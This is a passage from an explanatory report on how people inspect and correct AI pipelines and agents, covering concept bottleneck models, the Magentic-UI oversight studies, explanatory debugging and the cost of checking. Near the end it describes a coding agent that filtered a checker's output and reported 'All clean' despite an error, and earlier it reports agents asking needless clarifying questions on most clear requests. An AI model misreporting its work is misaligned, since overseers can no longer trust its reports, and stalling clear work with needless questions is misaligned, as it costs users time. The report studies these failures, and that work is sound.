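- change the input and look at the new result
- adjust the model

The question about small changes is particularly useful for checking steps. With payments of 1,040, the lender would refuse the loan if the income were below about 2,889. With an income of 3,600, it would refuse if the payments were above 1,296. A clerk who sees these limits knows that one misread digit in the income could reverse the decision, and has a good reason to open the scan. Changing the income to 2,600 also counts as a question if the clerk does it on a copy of the application.

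Weld and Bansal illustrate the idea with a dialogue of their own about a classifier that correctly labels a picture as a fish. The user worries that the classifier is relying on the background, asks for the most influential training images, then removes the background and tries again. The dialogue does not test whether people ask good questions.

In *Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue*, Lakkaraju, Slack and colleagues (2022) asked 26 practitioners what they wanted from explanations. Fourteen were doctors who also did research, and 12 were policy researchers who studied financial decisions such as loan approvals. All of them used explanation methods such as SHAP, but only 11 said they understood the technical details of any method. Twenty-five disliked that explanations did not allow for conversation, and 24 disliked not knowing how accurate the explanations were.

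| Request for a dialogue system | Practitioners who agreed, of 26 |
|---|---|
| No need to learn or write commands | 24 |
| State how accurate each explanation is | 24 |
| Remember the context and allow follow-up questions | 23 |
| Answer in real time | 21 |
| Choose which explanation method to run | 17 |

Several of these requests address faults that MYCIN's developers had found about 40 years earlier, especially the lack of memory for previous questions. But the interviews record what people said they wanted, not how they performed with a dialogue system. All the participants already used explanation tools, so they may have been keener on explanations than most clerks.

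The request for accuracy is harder to meet, but a system can help users check an answer themselves. For example, the answer "the income came from the payslip" would be much more useful if the system also opened the scan at the salary box.

### Replacing one intermediate output

A concept bottleneck model gives a learned system something like the lending pipeline's income field. One part of the model, *g*, predicts a list of named concepts from the input *x*, and a second part, *f*, predicts the result from those concepts alone:

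*ĉ* = *g*(*x*), *ŷ* = *f*(*ĉ*).

If the user sees that concept *j* is wrong, they can replace it with the right value and compute the result again:

*ŷ*′ = *f*(*ĉ*₁, …, *c*ⱼ, …, *ĉ*ₖ).

Suppose a model grades arthritis in knee X-rays from two concepts, bone spurs and a narrowed joint, each scored from 0 to 1. The grade is 0.5 plus the spur score plus 0.8 times the narrowing score. For one patient, the model scores spurs at 0.1 and narrowing at 0.9, so the grade is 1.32. A radiologist can see spurs clearly and changes the 0.1 to 1. The grade rises to 2.22, and the radiologist doesn't need to know anything about the rest of the model.

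Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (*Concept Bottleneck Models*, 2020) tested this on knee X-rays and on photographs of birds, where the concepts were attributes such as wing colour. On the X-rays, correcting two concepts reduced the typical error in the grade from more than 0.4 to about 0.3. The corrected values came from labels already in the dataset, so the experiment measured how much correct concepts help, but not how often a busy radiologist would supply them.

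How developers train the second part affects how well it uses corrections. If they train *f* on the true concepts, corrected values resemble its training data. If they train it on the predictions of *g*, it may learn to compensate for the errors in them. For example, if *g* always predicts half the true spur score, *f* can learn to double it, and a radiologist who enters the correct score will then get a grade that is too high. Koh and colleagues found that training *f* on true concepts gave better results once they had corrected most or all of the concepts. In the captioning system that Nushi and colleagues studied, the language model similarly could not always make good use of corrected words.

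Later researchers have tried to get more from each correction. Shin and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, found that choosing carefully which concepts to correct reduced errors much more than correcting the same number at random. Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, had the model learn how concepts vary together, so that correcting one also updates related ones. This saves the user work, but a mistaken correction can also spread to values the user never touched. Concepts can also carry information that their names do not describe, which makes the effect of a correction harder to predict.

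The lending pipeline has no such complication, because the later steps use the corrected income. But people also misread and mistype, so the new figure needs the same checks as the old one. If the clerk accidentally types 26,000 and the pipeline accepts manual entries without checking them, the correction is worse than the original error.

### Steering an agent while it works

An agent's intermediate outputs include plans and actions as well as figures. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source prototype of the same name from Microsoft Research that lets a user intervene in all of them. The prototype builds on Magentic-One, the team of agents whose failed runs are included in Who&When.

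Magentic-UI first shows the user a plan as a list of steps. The user can edit, add or delete steps, or ask for a different plan, and the agent starts only once the user accepts the plan. While the agent works, the user can pause it, send it an instruction or watch its browser. The user can also take over the browser, for instance to log in to a website, and then hand control back. The agent also asks for approval before actions that may be hard to undo, such as submitting an order. Users can choose how often it asks.

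These controls help users with different mistakes. Editing the plan doesn't help if the agent later types a wrong number into a form, but the user can take over the browser and correct it. An approval request lets the user stop the wrong number from being submitted, provided they can see what they are approving. If a lending agent's request reads only "Submit this application?", the clerk can't tell that the income is wrong. "Submit with a monthly income of 3,600?" gives the clerk a figure to compare with the payslip. All three controls depend on the user noticing a problem, which user studies of Magentic-UI have examined.

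Most of these corrections affect only the current task. But Magentic-UI can also save a plan for reuse, and then both the user's corrections and any mistakes the user has left in the plan affect later runs.

### Correcting a rule

*Interactive Transfer of Expertise* (Davis, 1979) describes TEIRESIAS, a program that helped medical experts correct MYCIN's rules without programming. In the paper's example, MYCIN has wrongly listed one organism, *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, and left out two that it should have listed. The expert enters these mistakes, and TEIRESIAS works back through the record of the session.

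TEIRESIAS first shows the expert the rule behind the wrong conclusion. One of the rule's conditions is that the organism's category is unknown. The expert confirms that the rule is correct but replies that the category should have been known. The program then displays the two rules that might have supplied the category and marks the condition that stopped each one from applying. The expert judges that both rules are correct and should not have applied here, so a rule must be missing.

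Tracing the error in this way also makes the correction easier to write. According to Davis, it is hard for an expert to say what the program ought to know about a patient, but easier to look at a mistake and say what knowledge would have prevented it. In the example, the expert needs only a rule that gives the right category for this patient.

The expert types the new rule in English. TEIRESIAS mistranslates it, turning each line into two conditions, and the expert corrects the translation. The program then compares the draft with existing rules about the same subject and shows that most of them also specify where the organism entered the body. The expert accepts this addition but declines another suggestion. TEIRESIAS then reruns the patient's case using the saved answers. With the new rule, the wrong organism disappears and the two missing ones appear. The program stores the expert's name,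 the date, the reason for the change and the patient whose case prompted it.

The demonstration was easier than a real repair because Davis had created the fault by deleting an existing rule, so a good correction was sure to exist. Rerunning the case shows only that the new rule works for that patient. The rule will also apply to every later patient who meets its conditions, and its conclusion may be wrong for some of them.

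For example, the lender might decide that the payslip reader should change a 3 to a 2 whenever the print is faint. Out of 100 faint payslips that the software reads as 3, perhaps 40 really contain a 2. The rule would correct those 40 and introduce errors in the other 60, yet it would pass a test on the original payslip. Sending faint payslips to the clerk would be safer. The lender should also try any new rule on a sample of past cases with known incomes, including many that the pipeline got right.

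A user can also teach an agent a whole procedure. In *The five Is*, Wahde and Virgolin (2021) propose conversational agents built from simple operations that anyone can follow, such as finding items, sorting them and picking one out. In their example, a user teaches an agent to answer questions about the *n*th largest city in a country. The user tells it to find all the cities, sort them by population in ascending order, take the *n*th item and return its name, and the agent acknowledges each instruction.

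The printed procedure is wrong because it sorts the cities in ascending order of size, so a request for the second largest returns the second smallest. With only Paris, Marseille, Lyon and Toulouse in the list, the agent would answer Lyon instead of Marseille. The paper also prints the explanation such an agent would give, which accurately describes the sorting but repeats the mistake.

The example supports Wahde and Virgolin's case for readable steps, because a reader can find the fault and fix it by changing one word. It also shows why an agent should test a new procedure on a question with a known answer before storing it. The user's instruction was itself faulty, so checking only whether the agent had followed it would not have revealed the error. Wahde and Virgolin make their proposal in a position paper, without an experiment.

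### Changing what a model has learned

Some models are simple enough for a person to edit directly. Weld and Bansal describe one that predicts the risk of dying from pneumonia by adding up contributions from individual features, such as age, and from some pairs of features. A doctor can inspect each contribution as a graph. One graph showed that a history of asthma lowered the predicted risk, probably because asthma patients received prompt and aggressive treatment. A patient with asthma who had not received such treatment could be in serious danger, yet the model would rate the risk as low.

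An expert can set the contribution of asthma to zero or redraw the graph. But zero isn't quite right either, since doctors expect asthma to raise the risk. Weld and Bansal suggest instead adding a feature that records whether a lung specialist had seen the patient recently, and retraining the model. That would deal with the cause of the misleading pattern, if the hospital has the data.

A large neural network is much harder for users to edit. They normally see a simplified explanation of the network, and many changes to the network could produce the same change in the explanation. Weld and Bansal therefore doubt that anyone will find a general method for turning an edited explanation into the right change to the network.

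In explanatory debugging, a system shows the user how it reaches its decisions and lets the user correct that reasoning. *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) describes an early example, EluciDebug, which sorts email. It uses a naive Bayes classifier, which starts with the odds of each category and multiplies them by a factor for each word. EluciDebug shows the user which words matter and how much, and lets the user change their importance.

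Suppose the odds that a message is about work start at 2 to 1. The word "meeting" multiplies them by 3 and "baseball" by 0.25, which gives 1.5 to 1, so the classifier files a colleague's message about a baseball game under work. If the user strengthens the effect of "baseball" by lowering its factor to 0.125, the odds fall to 0.75 to 1 and the message moves to the personal folder. Correcting only the message's label would have marked the result as wrong without indicating that "baseball" should count for more.

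Todd Kulesza and colleagues, who built EluciDebug, set out principles for this kind of system. Teso and colleagues summarise them as follows:

- Let users learn about the system gradually, as they use it.
- Explain the model's reasoning truthfully, without oversimplifying it.
- Include everything that plays an important part in the decision.
- Don't overwhelm the user.
- Make explanations something the user can act on.
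- Make changes easy to reverse.
- Always honour the user's feedback.
- Show what effect the feedback has had.

As Teso and colleagues point out, these principles are in tension. For example, a complete explanation can easily overwhelm the user. Always honouring feedback is risky if the user is wrong, so it is more important that changes are easy to reverse.

In *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (2015), Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues compared EluciDebug with a version that learned only from labels. People who used EluciDebug understood the system 52 per cent better and corrected its mistakes up to twice as efficiently. They were sorting messages about two sports, using a classifier whose reasoning can be shown on a screen. The result is good for that kind of system, but users could not correct a network that reads scans in the same way, because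 it has no list of words to adjust.

### Training on a corrected explanation

For a neural network, developers can turn a person's correction into part of the training. In *Right for the Right Reasons* (2017), Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez have people mark the parts of an input that should not matter. Training then penalises the model for relying on them:

loss = −Σₖ *y*ₖ log *p*ₖ + *λ* Σ_d (*A*_d · ∂/∂*x*_d Σₖ log *p*ₖ)².

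The first term extends the penalty used to train verifiers to any number of possible answers, each with its own label *y*ₖ and probability *p*ₖ. In the second, *A*_d is 1 if a person has marked input *d* as irrelevant and 0 if not. The derivative measures how much the model's probabilities react to a small change in that input. The number *λ* sets how heavily the reaction counts. (The full method also includes a standard penalty that discourages large weights.)

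The payslip reader might have learned to guess incomes from an employer's logo because most employees of that firm in the training data earned about 3,600. The clerk marks the logo as irrelevant. If *λ* is 10 and the derivative at one pixel of the logo is 0.3, that pixel adds 0.9 to the loss. Once training has reduced the derivative to 0.01, the pixel adds 0.001. Training therefore pushes the model away from using the logo, even when the logo would have given the right answer.

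Teso and colleagues list CAIPI among the methods that change the data instead of the loss. For the payslip reader, a developer could make copies of the payslip with different logos but the same income, and add them to the training data. This works with almost any model, because it needs no access to the model's derivatives.

Neither method specifies what the model should use instead. A reader that can no longer rely on the logo may start to rely on the paper colour, which also identifies the employer, so the clerk would have to inspect new explanations after retraining and perhaps correct them again. The methods also wouldn't help much with a smudged 2 if the reader was already using the right digit but misreading it.

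### Three ways to stop an agent's needless questions

In *Human Interventions as Labels*, Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026) compare three ways to correct the same failure: an instruction, a change to the model's internal computation, and further training. Their agent gets a short request and a list of three items. It should act if only one item fits the request and ask a question if more than one does. Most of the models they studied asked needless questions on 84 to 90 per cent of clear requests.

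One paper uses each intervention by an overseer to label the moment when the model went wrong. Despite its title, the interventions come from a program that knows the right item, not from people supervising the agent. An independent annotator who judged 60 cases agreed closely with the program (0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement). The method requires a model that asks needless questions but sometimes acts directly, and only five of the 13 model families considered did both.

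Zavattari and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict, from the numbers inside a model just before it replies, whether it is about to ask a question. They then shifted those numbers in the direction the classifier associated with acting. Depending on the model, this turned 72 to 100 per cent of needless questions in new cases into direct actions. Shifts in random directions changed almost none, but they used a milder setting. At that same setting, which makes the comparison fairer, the learned direction changed only 12 to 20 per cent in four models and 75 per cent in the fifth, still clearly more than the random shifts.

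A second classifier used the numbers inside each model to predict whether the request was ambiguous. In four of the five models, it classified the request as clear even when the model asked a needless question. The researchers altered this internal signal in two models, with almost no effect on whether the agent asked. Training the four models to recognise ambiguity would therefore probably be a waste of effort. The fifth model, Phi-4, did seem less certain when it asked, so better recognition might help it.

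An instruction not to ask unnecessary questions, the obvious correction, made things worse on Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model. In three runs, the overseer's interventions rose from 67, 65 and 72 to 80, 66 and 82. Zavattari and colleagues tried only one such instruction here, and a better one might have worked.

Shifting the model's internal numbers worked much better. The researchers did this only when one classifier indicated a clear request and the other indicated that the agent was about to ask. Interventions fell to 9, 0 and 2. The total number of failures is a better measure, because the overseer watches only some of the cases and watches fewer as its trust grows. That total fell from 91, 86 and 95 to 24, 17 and 16, in runs of 200 requests. However, the agent also acted on ambiguous requests without asking slightly more often, and sending the wrong document is usually worse than asking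 one question too many. Out of about 100 ambiguous requests in each run, the number it acted on without asking rose from 8 to 11, 6 to 8 and 5 to 9.

The researchers also tried to make the correction permanent by training a small set of additional parameters on the overseer's corrections. They tested two versions, one with parameters added only to the layers where the shift had worked and one with parameters added to every layer. To pass, a model had to cut interventions by at least half, reduce a combined measure of watching and intervening by half, keep almost all of its necessary questions and perform about as well on other tasks.

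| Model | Selected layers only | All layers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Passed 3 of 3 runs | Passed 0 of 3; asked too few necessary questions |
| Gemma 2 2B | Failed its only run; never asked | Passed its only run |
| OLMo 3 7B | Passed 0 of 3; asked too few necessary questions | Passed 3 of 3 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | Passed 0 of 3; lost about half or more of its necessary questions | Passed 2 of 3 |
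| Phi-4 | Passed 1 of 3; the other runs reduced the overseer's work too little | Passed 3 of 3 |

Knowing where a failure arises did not generally help repair it. Training only the selected layers passed in 4 of 13 runs, compared with 9 of 13 for training all layers. Both methods could also harm behaviour that had been right. Gemma stopped asking about ambiguous requests, and Qwen, after training on all layers, began repeating questions the user had already answered. Zavattari and colleagues twice wrote down a rule to predict which method would succeed, but both rules failed on new models. Until someone finds a rule that works, developers will have to test each edited model on cases it used to get right.

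The payslip reader has the same risk. If the lender retrains it on corrected scans where it had misread a 2 as a 3, it may start to misread genuine 3s. A test set made up of past mistakes would not reveal this.

An earlier failure in the same project was fixed without changing the model. In 45 to 67 per cent of cases, agents asked a reasonable question, received an answer and asked again. The surrounding software had not included the agent's first question in what it sent back. When the researchers added it, the repeated questions stopped in both models they tested. A step that fails this way may be correct given its input, so a developer should check that input before trying to correct the model.

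### Asking for feedback can lower trust

Corrections also affect how people see the system. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020, *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust and Impressions of Model Accuracy*) ran an experiment in which some participants gave feedback on a system that detected objects in images. These participants trusted the system less and thought it less accurate, even when its accuracy improved in response.

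Correcting mistakes may lower people's trust because it makes them pay attention to the mistakes. Lower trust is not necessarily bad, because a clerk who trusts the payslip reader too much will not open the scans. But if trust falls even as the reader improves, the clerk may waste time rechecking figures that are now reliable. A measured error rate, updated after each change, would give the clerk a better basis for deciding how much to check.

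In *No Explainability without Accountability* (2020), Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues found that people became frustrated when they saw explanations from a lower-quality model but could not give feedback. Participants also expected the model to improve whether or not they had given feedback.

Because of this expectation, the clerk may change 3,600 to 2,600 and wrongly assume that the payslip reader has learned from the correction. The software has changed only that one application, so the screen should show how far the correction reaches next to the new figure, for example "Changed for this application only".

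## Do people find the errors when they are shown the steps?

The clerk can correct an income of 3,600 only after noticing that it is wrong. The evidence is mixed on whether showing people the steps helps them notice errors. In one experiment, people who reviewed an agent's finished work missed nearly half of its wrong answers, and a display designed to guide them to the errors did not change that share. In another study, analysts often found faults in calculations by looking at the data behind each step.

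### Users and agent working together

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three studies of Magentic-UI, the prototype that lets users edit an agent's plan and take over its browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm who had some experience with agents.

In the first study, participants gave the agent three tasks at once. They could read its plan, a description of each action and summaries of groups of actions, and look at screenshots or watch the browser live. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets for four visits. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer.

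The most common error, which occurred six times, was that the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them then got the right answer. The agent also assumed the family lived outside Washington state, which affects the price. Only two participants noticed this, one because Magentic-UI asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

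The figure of 10 out of 12 is for the user and agent together, not the share of errors that people missed. Some users saw the problem but could not get it fixed. The task was also unusually open to interpretation because the aquarium charged different prices on different days. On a simpler task, adding a pizza to a shopping basket, only one of nine completed attempts failed. That user had believed a log entry that listed three added items when the agent had added only two.

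Participants did not always check a step that looked suspicious. One noticed that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website, remarked that this defeated the point, and decided to trust it anyway.

### Flowcharts, citations and checklists

Participants in the second study did not run the agent. They imagined returning to a finished task and judged whether the answer was correct, with "insufficient information" as a third option. The researchers prepared three kinds of summary by hand:

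- a flowchart of the agent's main actions
- a short justification of the answer with citations, which opened the relevant screenshots
- a specification, made up of a checklist of requirements the answer had to meet and a list of assumptions the agent had made

The full trace was available beside every summary. Eight of the 12 participants had also taken part in the first study.

| Summary | Wrong answers recognised | Right answers accepted | Average review time |
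|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citations | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

The first column is a detection rate, which was highest for the specification. But the percentages correspond to 9, 12 and 15 out of 23 judgments, so the flowchart and the specification differ by only six judgments. Each summary also had its own three questions, two with wrong answers and one with a right answer. For one flowchart question, the agent had to find a link to the dog genome files current in May 2020, and its wrong link led to an official-looking genome database. People might have missed that error with any of the summaries.

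The scoring was uneven too. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues accepted "insufficient information" as a correct response to both wrong answers in the citation set, but to only one of the two in each of the other sets.

Part of the specification's advantage may have come from the extra work people did with it. They spent about two minutes longer on each question and turned to the full trace eight times, compared with four times for the flowchart and twice for the citations. Several participants found the specification confusing because it separated the facts from the order in which the agent had found them, and they may have gone back to the trace as a result. If so, a summary that is harder to accept at face value could lead to better checking, though users may dislike it.

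### Why a sensible process is persuasive

According to the researchers, people missed the errors because a reasonable-looking process persuaded them that the result was right. Half of the participants in the second study gave this kind of reason for accepting a wrong answer. One wrote that they could have followed a similar process themselves. Four participants pointed to the evidence on the screen, as if a screenshot meant that the agent had read it correctly.

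A sensible process is weak evidence that an answer is right, because wrong answers often come from sensible processes too. Suppose an agent's process looks sensible in 95 per cent of the runs that end in a right answer and 85 per cent of those that end in a wrong one. If half of its answers are right, seeing a sensible process should raise a user's confidence in an answer from 50 to only 53 per cent.

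A flowchart can still reveal a missing step. One participant correctly rejected an answer about family hikes because the agent had never checked whether the people recommending the hikes had children. A step that the agent carried out badly is much harder to spot, because its box in the flowchart looks the same as it would if the agent had done the step well.

This explanation fits the order of the results, since the flowchart emphasizes process most and had the lowest detection rate. The reasons participants gave are less conclusive. People who have to justify accepting an answer may cite the process because it is in front of them, even if they accepted the answer because they had run out of patience. Participants also cited the process when they were right to accept an answer, so citing it doesn't by itself distinguish good judgments from bad ones.

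### A new display and the same missed errors

The third study was better controlled. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with a display close to the original Magentic-UI one and four with a new display. Half of the answers in each set were wrong, and the researchers balanced which tasks went with which display. Participants could use a web browser freely and had about five minutes per task.

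The new display kept the full trace and added the specification. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, and a red cross if the evidence contradicted this. Clicking a requirement or an assumption took the user to the relevant text and screenshot. The counts below were calculated from the published percentages and averages.

| | Original display | New display |
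|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers recognised | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time to recognise a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer (1 to 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The detection rate was 54 per cent with either display. Overall accuracy rose from 73 to 77 per cent with the new display, but only because nobody using it rejected a right answer.

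The change in confidence is more worrying. With the original display, people who accepted a wrong answer were noticeably less confident than people who accepted a right one, so a manager could have used their confidence to decide which answers to check again. With the new display, that difference disappeared, and confidence no longer helped identify answers that might be wrong.

The green ticks may have contributed, as Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers based the ticks on the agent's own account, so if the agent wrongly reported meeting a requirement, the display showed a tick. The ticks looked like the results of checks, but nobody had checked the steps. A checklist filled in by an independent verifier might not have the same effect, but this experiment does not show whether it would.

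The third study also complicates the explanation that people miss errors because the process looks plausible. Participants cited a reasonable process less often than in the second study, yet they still missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. One participant said that the planning steps, requirements and assumptions all made sense, and concluded that the result was right. A list of sensible requirements may persuade people in much the same way as a list of sensible steps.

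These effects are uncertain because there were only 12 participants. The 95 per cent interval for the time saved in finding errors includes zero, and the interval for the rise in confidence in missed errors only just excludes it. Many participants also used the browser to do the task themselves, which may have hidden a difference between the displays.

The agent in the second study ran on GPT-4o and the one in the third on GPT-5, and OpenAI has since released stronger models. A newer agent would probably answer more of these questions correctly, but that would not make people better at catching the remaining errors, which may be subtler. People who rarely see errors may also look less carefully than participants who knew they were there to find them.

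### Checking an analysis against its data

In *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?*, Gu, Shang and colleagues (2023) watched 22 professionals from a large software company check analyses by OpenAI's Code Interpreter. The interface showed a plain-language explanation, the code, the original data table, a table for each major intermediate result and summary charts. Participants could sort and filter every table. Eight of the ten tasks had errors, and participants carried out 52 reviews, 39 of them on faulty analyses.

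In 41 of the 52 reviews, people began with the procedure, asking what the AI had done. They turned mainly to the data on 17 of the 31 occasions when they had noticed a possible issue but not yet confirmed an error.

One task shows why the data tables were useful. The prompt asked for the five top-rated Nivea products, and the AI left out a separate brand called "Nivea Men". Selecting the Nivea rows and sorting them by rating sounds right, so someone reading only the explanation could easily approve it. One participant spotted the other brand in the tables. Another suspected the same omission and filtered the original table to confirm it.

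The study shows how people used the data, but not whether the data raised the detection rate, because it had no comparison group without the tables. Participants raised at least one issue in 34 of the 52 reviews, but some of those reviews were of correct analyses.

The procedure also misled two participants, much as it had misled users of Magentic-UI. One distrusted a result table at first, but compared the explanation and code with the data and decided that the result looked more or less correct. The other used the AI's explanation to work out what the answer should look like, then took the matching result as confirmation, although the expectation and the result came from the same faulty reasoning.

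*Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition* (Kazemitabaar, Grossman and colleagues, 2024) describes two tools that let analysts intervene before the analysis is complete. One pairs an editable assumption with the corresponding code at each step. The other divides the whole task into editable assumptions about the relevant columns, an editable plan and the code. A third, conversational version solves the whole task and then accepts follow-up requests.

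Such tools suit errors like one in the study by Gu and colleagues, where the AI had to say how many items bought in November were returned. It added up the units returned, but the person asking wanted the number of different products. A line reading "count the quantity of items returned" would show the analyst that choice before any number appeared, though the analyst would still have to recognise that it was wrong.

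Several differences may explain why the data tables seem more helpful than the agent's screenshots. One is that the steps were simpler. Filtering, sorting and averaging have exact meanings, and a person can repeat them on the same table. A web search involves many small decisions about which page to open and which source to trust. A participant in the third Magentic-UI study complained that they could check individual facts but not whether the search was complete.

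The analysts could also see all the evidence. The missing brand was in the original table, regardless of what the AI wrote. By contrast, if a web agent never opens the page with the youth price, its screenshots can't show the user that price. Some pipelines are closer to the data-analysis case. A clerk can compare the recorded income with a single payslip, and so is better able to find an error than someone reviewing an open-ended web search.

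Knowledge of the subject also helped. Without reading any code, one participant noticed that *Jurassic World* was in a list of Bollywood films, and another thought that 2,800 flights in a day sounded like a lot. But general knowledge may not be enough for specialised questions. Gomm, de Rijke and Hulsebos (2026), in *Open Tabular Insight Extraction*, give the example of a health officer who asks for the average level of nitrogen dioxide in each borough of a city. Every calculation could be right, but the averages would reflect where the sensors are rather than where people are exposed. Probably only someone who knew how the city had placed its sensors would object.

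The conditions in Gu and colleagues' study favoured careful checking. Participants began with a practice task that contained an error, received a clear statement of what the analysis should achieve, and worked at their own pace. The researchers also prepared extra intermediate tables by hand. An analyst with a deadline and a less helpful interface would probably catch fewer errors.

### How software developers check agents' work

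People who use agents at work decide for themselves how much to check. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 software developers in July and August 2025. Most were experienced programmers who used agents daily, and 12 worked at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked.

The developers did much of their work before the agent started. They wrote standing instructions, blocked dangerous actions, drafted plans with the agent and divided the work into small pieces that they could test separately. They rarely watched the agent while it worked. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that small tasks made watching less necessary, because the agent finished quickly and the developer could review the result. Developers who give agents longer tasks may not be able to rely on reviewing the result afterwards.

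Some developers became suspicious only when a run took unusually long or a conversation went on for too many turns. These signs take no effort to monitor, but an agent can also make a serious mistake in a short run.

After the agent finished, the developers used four shortcuts to review its work. The errors in the last column are illustrative and do not come from the interviews.

| Shortcut | What the developer relies on | An error it could miss |
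|---|---|---|
| Judge the plan | The agent did what the plan describes | A sound step that the agent skipped or carried out badly |
| Run the tests | Code that passes is correct | A case that nobody wrote a test for |
| Skim | Problems will stand out in the code, summary or diagram | One wrong condition in a long function |
| Trust the agent on unfamiliar ground | The agent knows more than the developer | Misuse of a library the developer has never used |

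The flowchart seemed to encourage people to judge the work by its plan. Running tests is more reliable because a test runs the code itself, but the result depends on which tests people choose. One developer argued that if people took full responsibility for the tests, nobody would need to read the code. Somebody would still have to check the tests and notice if any were missing.

Trusting the agent on unfamiliar ground is the riskiest of the four, because it removes the check where the developer knows least. One participant had released a feature in Go, a programming language he had not known a month earlier. He had read every line and thought the code looked legitimate, but reading every line catches errors only if the reader can recognise them.

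The same developers could be much stricter. One approved every line of code in a larger system, because colleagues would make decisions based on his understanding of it. Another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes that only had to work in a demonstration. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025), based on observing 13 experienced developers and surveying 99, also found that they valued agents for productivity but kept control of design and implementation.

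In *I'm Not Reading All of That*, Catalan, Monderin and colleagues (2026) watched four software engineers use an agent called Cline to write a program that found and copied data in Excel files. All four concentrated hardest at the planning stage. While the agent wrote and ran the code, two looked away from the screen, and two quickly moved on to the next step without reading what had just appeared. At the end, they checked the Excel file more closely than the code.

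When the researchers asked about the program afterwards, none of the four engineers knew how many functions it had, and only two could explain what the first function did. Not knowing the number doesn't prove that someone checked badly, and four people doing one task can't establish a general pattern. But Catalan and colleagues plausibly suggest that people start with the easiest check that could confirm success and look deeper only if it fails. One engineer, for example, saw inconsistencies in the output and gave the agent clearer instructions until it got the result right. An error that left the Excel file looking normal would not have prompted a closer look.

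### What a check costs

These habits are easier to understand when we consider the time and effort a person needs to decide whether an output is right. If checking an answer takes as long as producing it, the agent has saved no work.

The second Magentic-UI study gives a rough comparison. Before each review, participants estimated how long the task would take them by hand.

| Summary | Estimated time by hand | Average review time |
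|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 7.5 minutes | 6.5 minutes |
| Citations | 7.7 minutes | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 7.1 minutes | 8.7 minutes |

Reviewing with the flowchart or the citations took about a minute less than the estimated time for doing the task, and reviewing with the specification took longer than the estimate. The comparison is somewhat biased against the summaries, because the review times include thinking aloud and writing answers, and the scale for the estimates stopped at "10+". Even so, the saving was small given that reviewers missed between a third and three-fifths of the wrong answers.

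A user with an agent's answer can accept it unread, check it or do the task by hand. Let *T* be the time the task takes by hand, *c* the time a check takes and *L* the loss from an error that nobody catches, measured in minutes of work. As before, *e* is the share of answers that are wrong and *d* is the detection rate. If the user makes no mistakes by hand, raises no false alarms and redoes the task after finding an error, the average costs are:

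- accept the answer unread: *eL*
- check it: *c* + *edT* + *e*(1 − *d*)*L*
- do the task by hand: *T*

Checking is better than accepting the answer unread when *c* is less than *ed*(*L* − *T*), so it pays more as errors become more common or more expensive. But expensive errors also make it more costly to miss one, which favours doing the task by hand. Combining the two comparisons shows that checking can be the cheapest choice, for some size of loss, only if

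*c* < *d*(1 − *e*)*T*.

Suppose one answer in five is wrong and the task takes 7.5 minutes by hand. A check that takes four minutes and finds half of the errors, roughly what people managed in the third Magentic-UI study, is never the best choice, because it would have to take less than three minutes. If a missed error would lose the user little time, the user should accept the answer unread, and if it would lose a lot, the user should do the task by hand. A one-minute check that finds half of the errors is the best choice when a missed error would lose the user between 17.5 and 57.5 minutes. A four-minute check that finds 90 per cent of errors is best when the loss would be between about 30 and 107.5 minutes.

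Repeating a calculation can be worthwhile if people also make mistakes by hand. A bank might have two people work out the same figure independently, even though this doubles the work, because a large payment to the wrong account would cost far more than the extra time.

The obvious way to check the payslip reader is for the clerk to read the payslip and confirm the income, which is no quicker than doing the task by hand. A simple automatic check, such as adding the deductions to the take-home pay, can narrow down which payslips the clerk has to open.

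Corrections add to the time users spend checking. Developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues that they had to review the code again after every fix, because the agent might have changed something else. If a review takes four minutes and the user has to repeat it after each of two fixes, they spend 12 minutes checking a task that would have taken 7.5 minutes by hand.

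## Does the report match what the system did?

Developers who don't watch an agent work usually rely on the message it writes at the end. To check that message, they need something to compare it with. A coding agent can leave three records of a task:

- The stated plan lists what the agent intends to do.
- The execution log lists the actions the agent took, such as opening a file or running a command. The software around the model writes each entry as the action happens.
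- The self-report is the agent's own account of what it did, usually its final message.

The model writes both the plan and the self-report, so the same mistake can appear in both. Only the log is independent of the model. It records a test run if the agent ran the tests, whatever the model wrote in its self-report.

But the model still chooses the commands, which determine what the log can show. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that ran a code checker but kept only the output lines containing the word "Checked". Those lines contained only a count of the files and a note that the checker had applied no fixes. The agent reported "All clean", but a later check found a formatting error.

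### One action in eleven

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared the three records in 5,851 sessions that developers had recorded while working on their own projects. The logs contain 355,942 actions. A language model extracted planned steps and claims from the agents' text, and the researchers then sorted these and the logged actions into six types, such as reading, writing (which includes editing) and executing.

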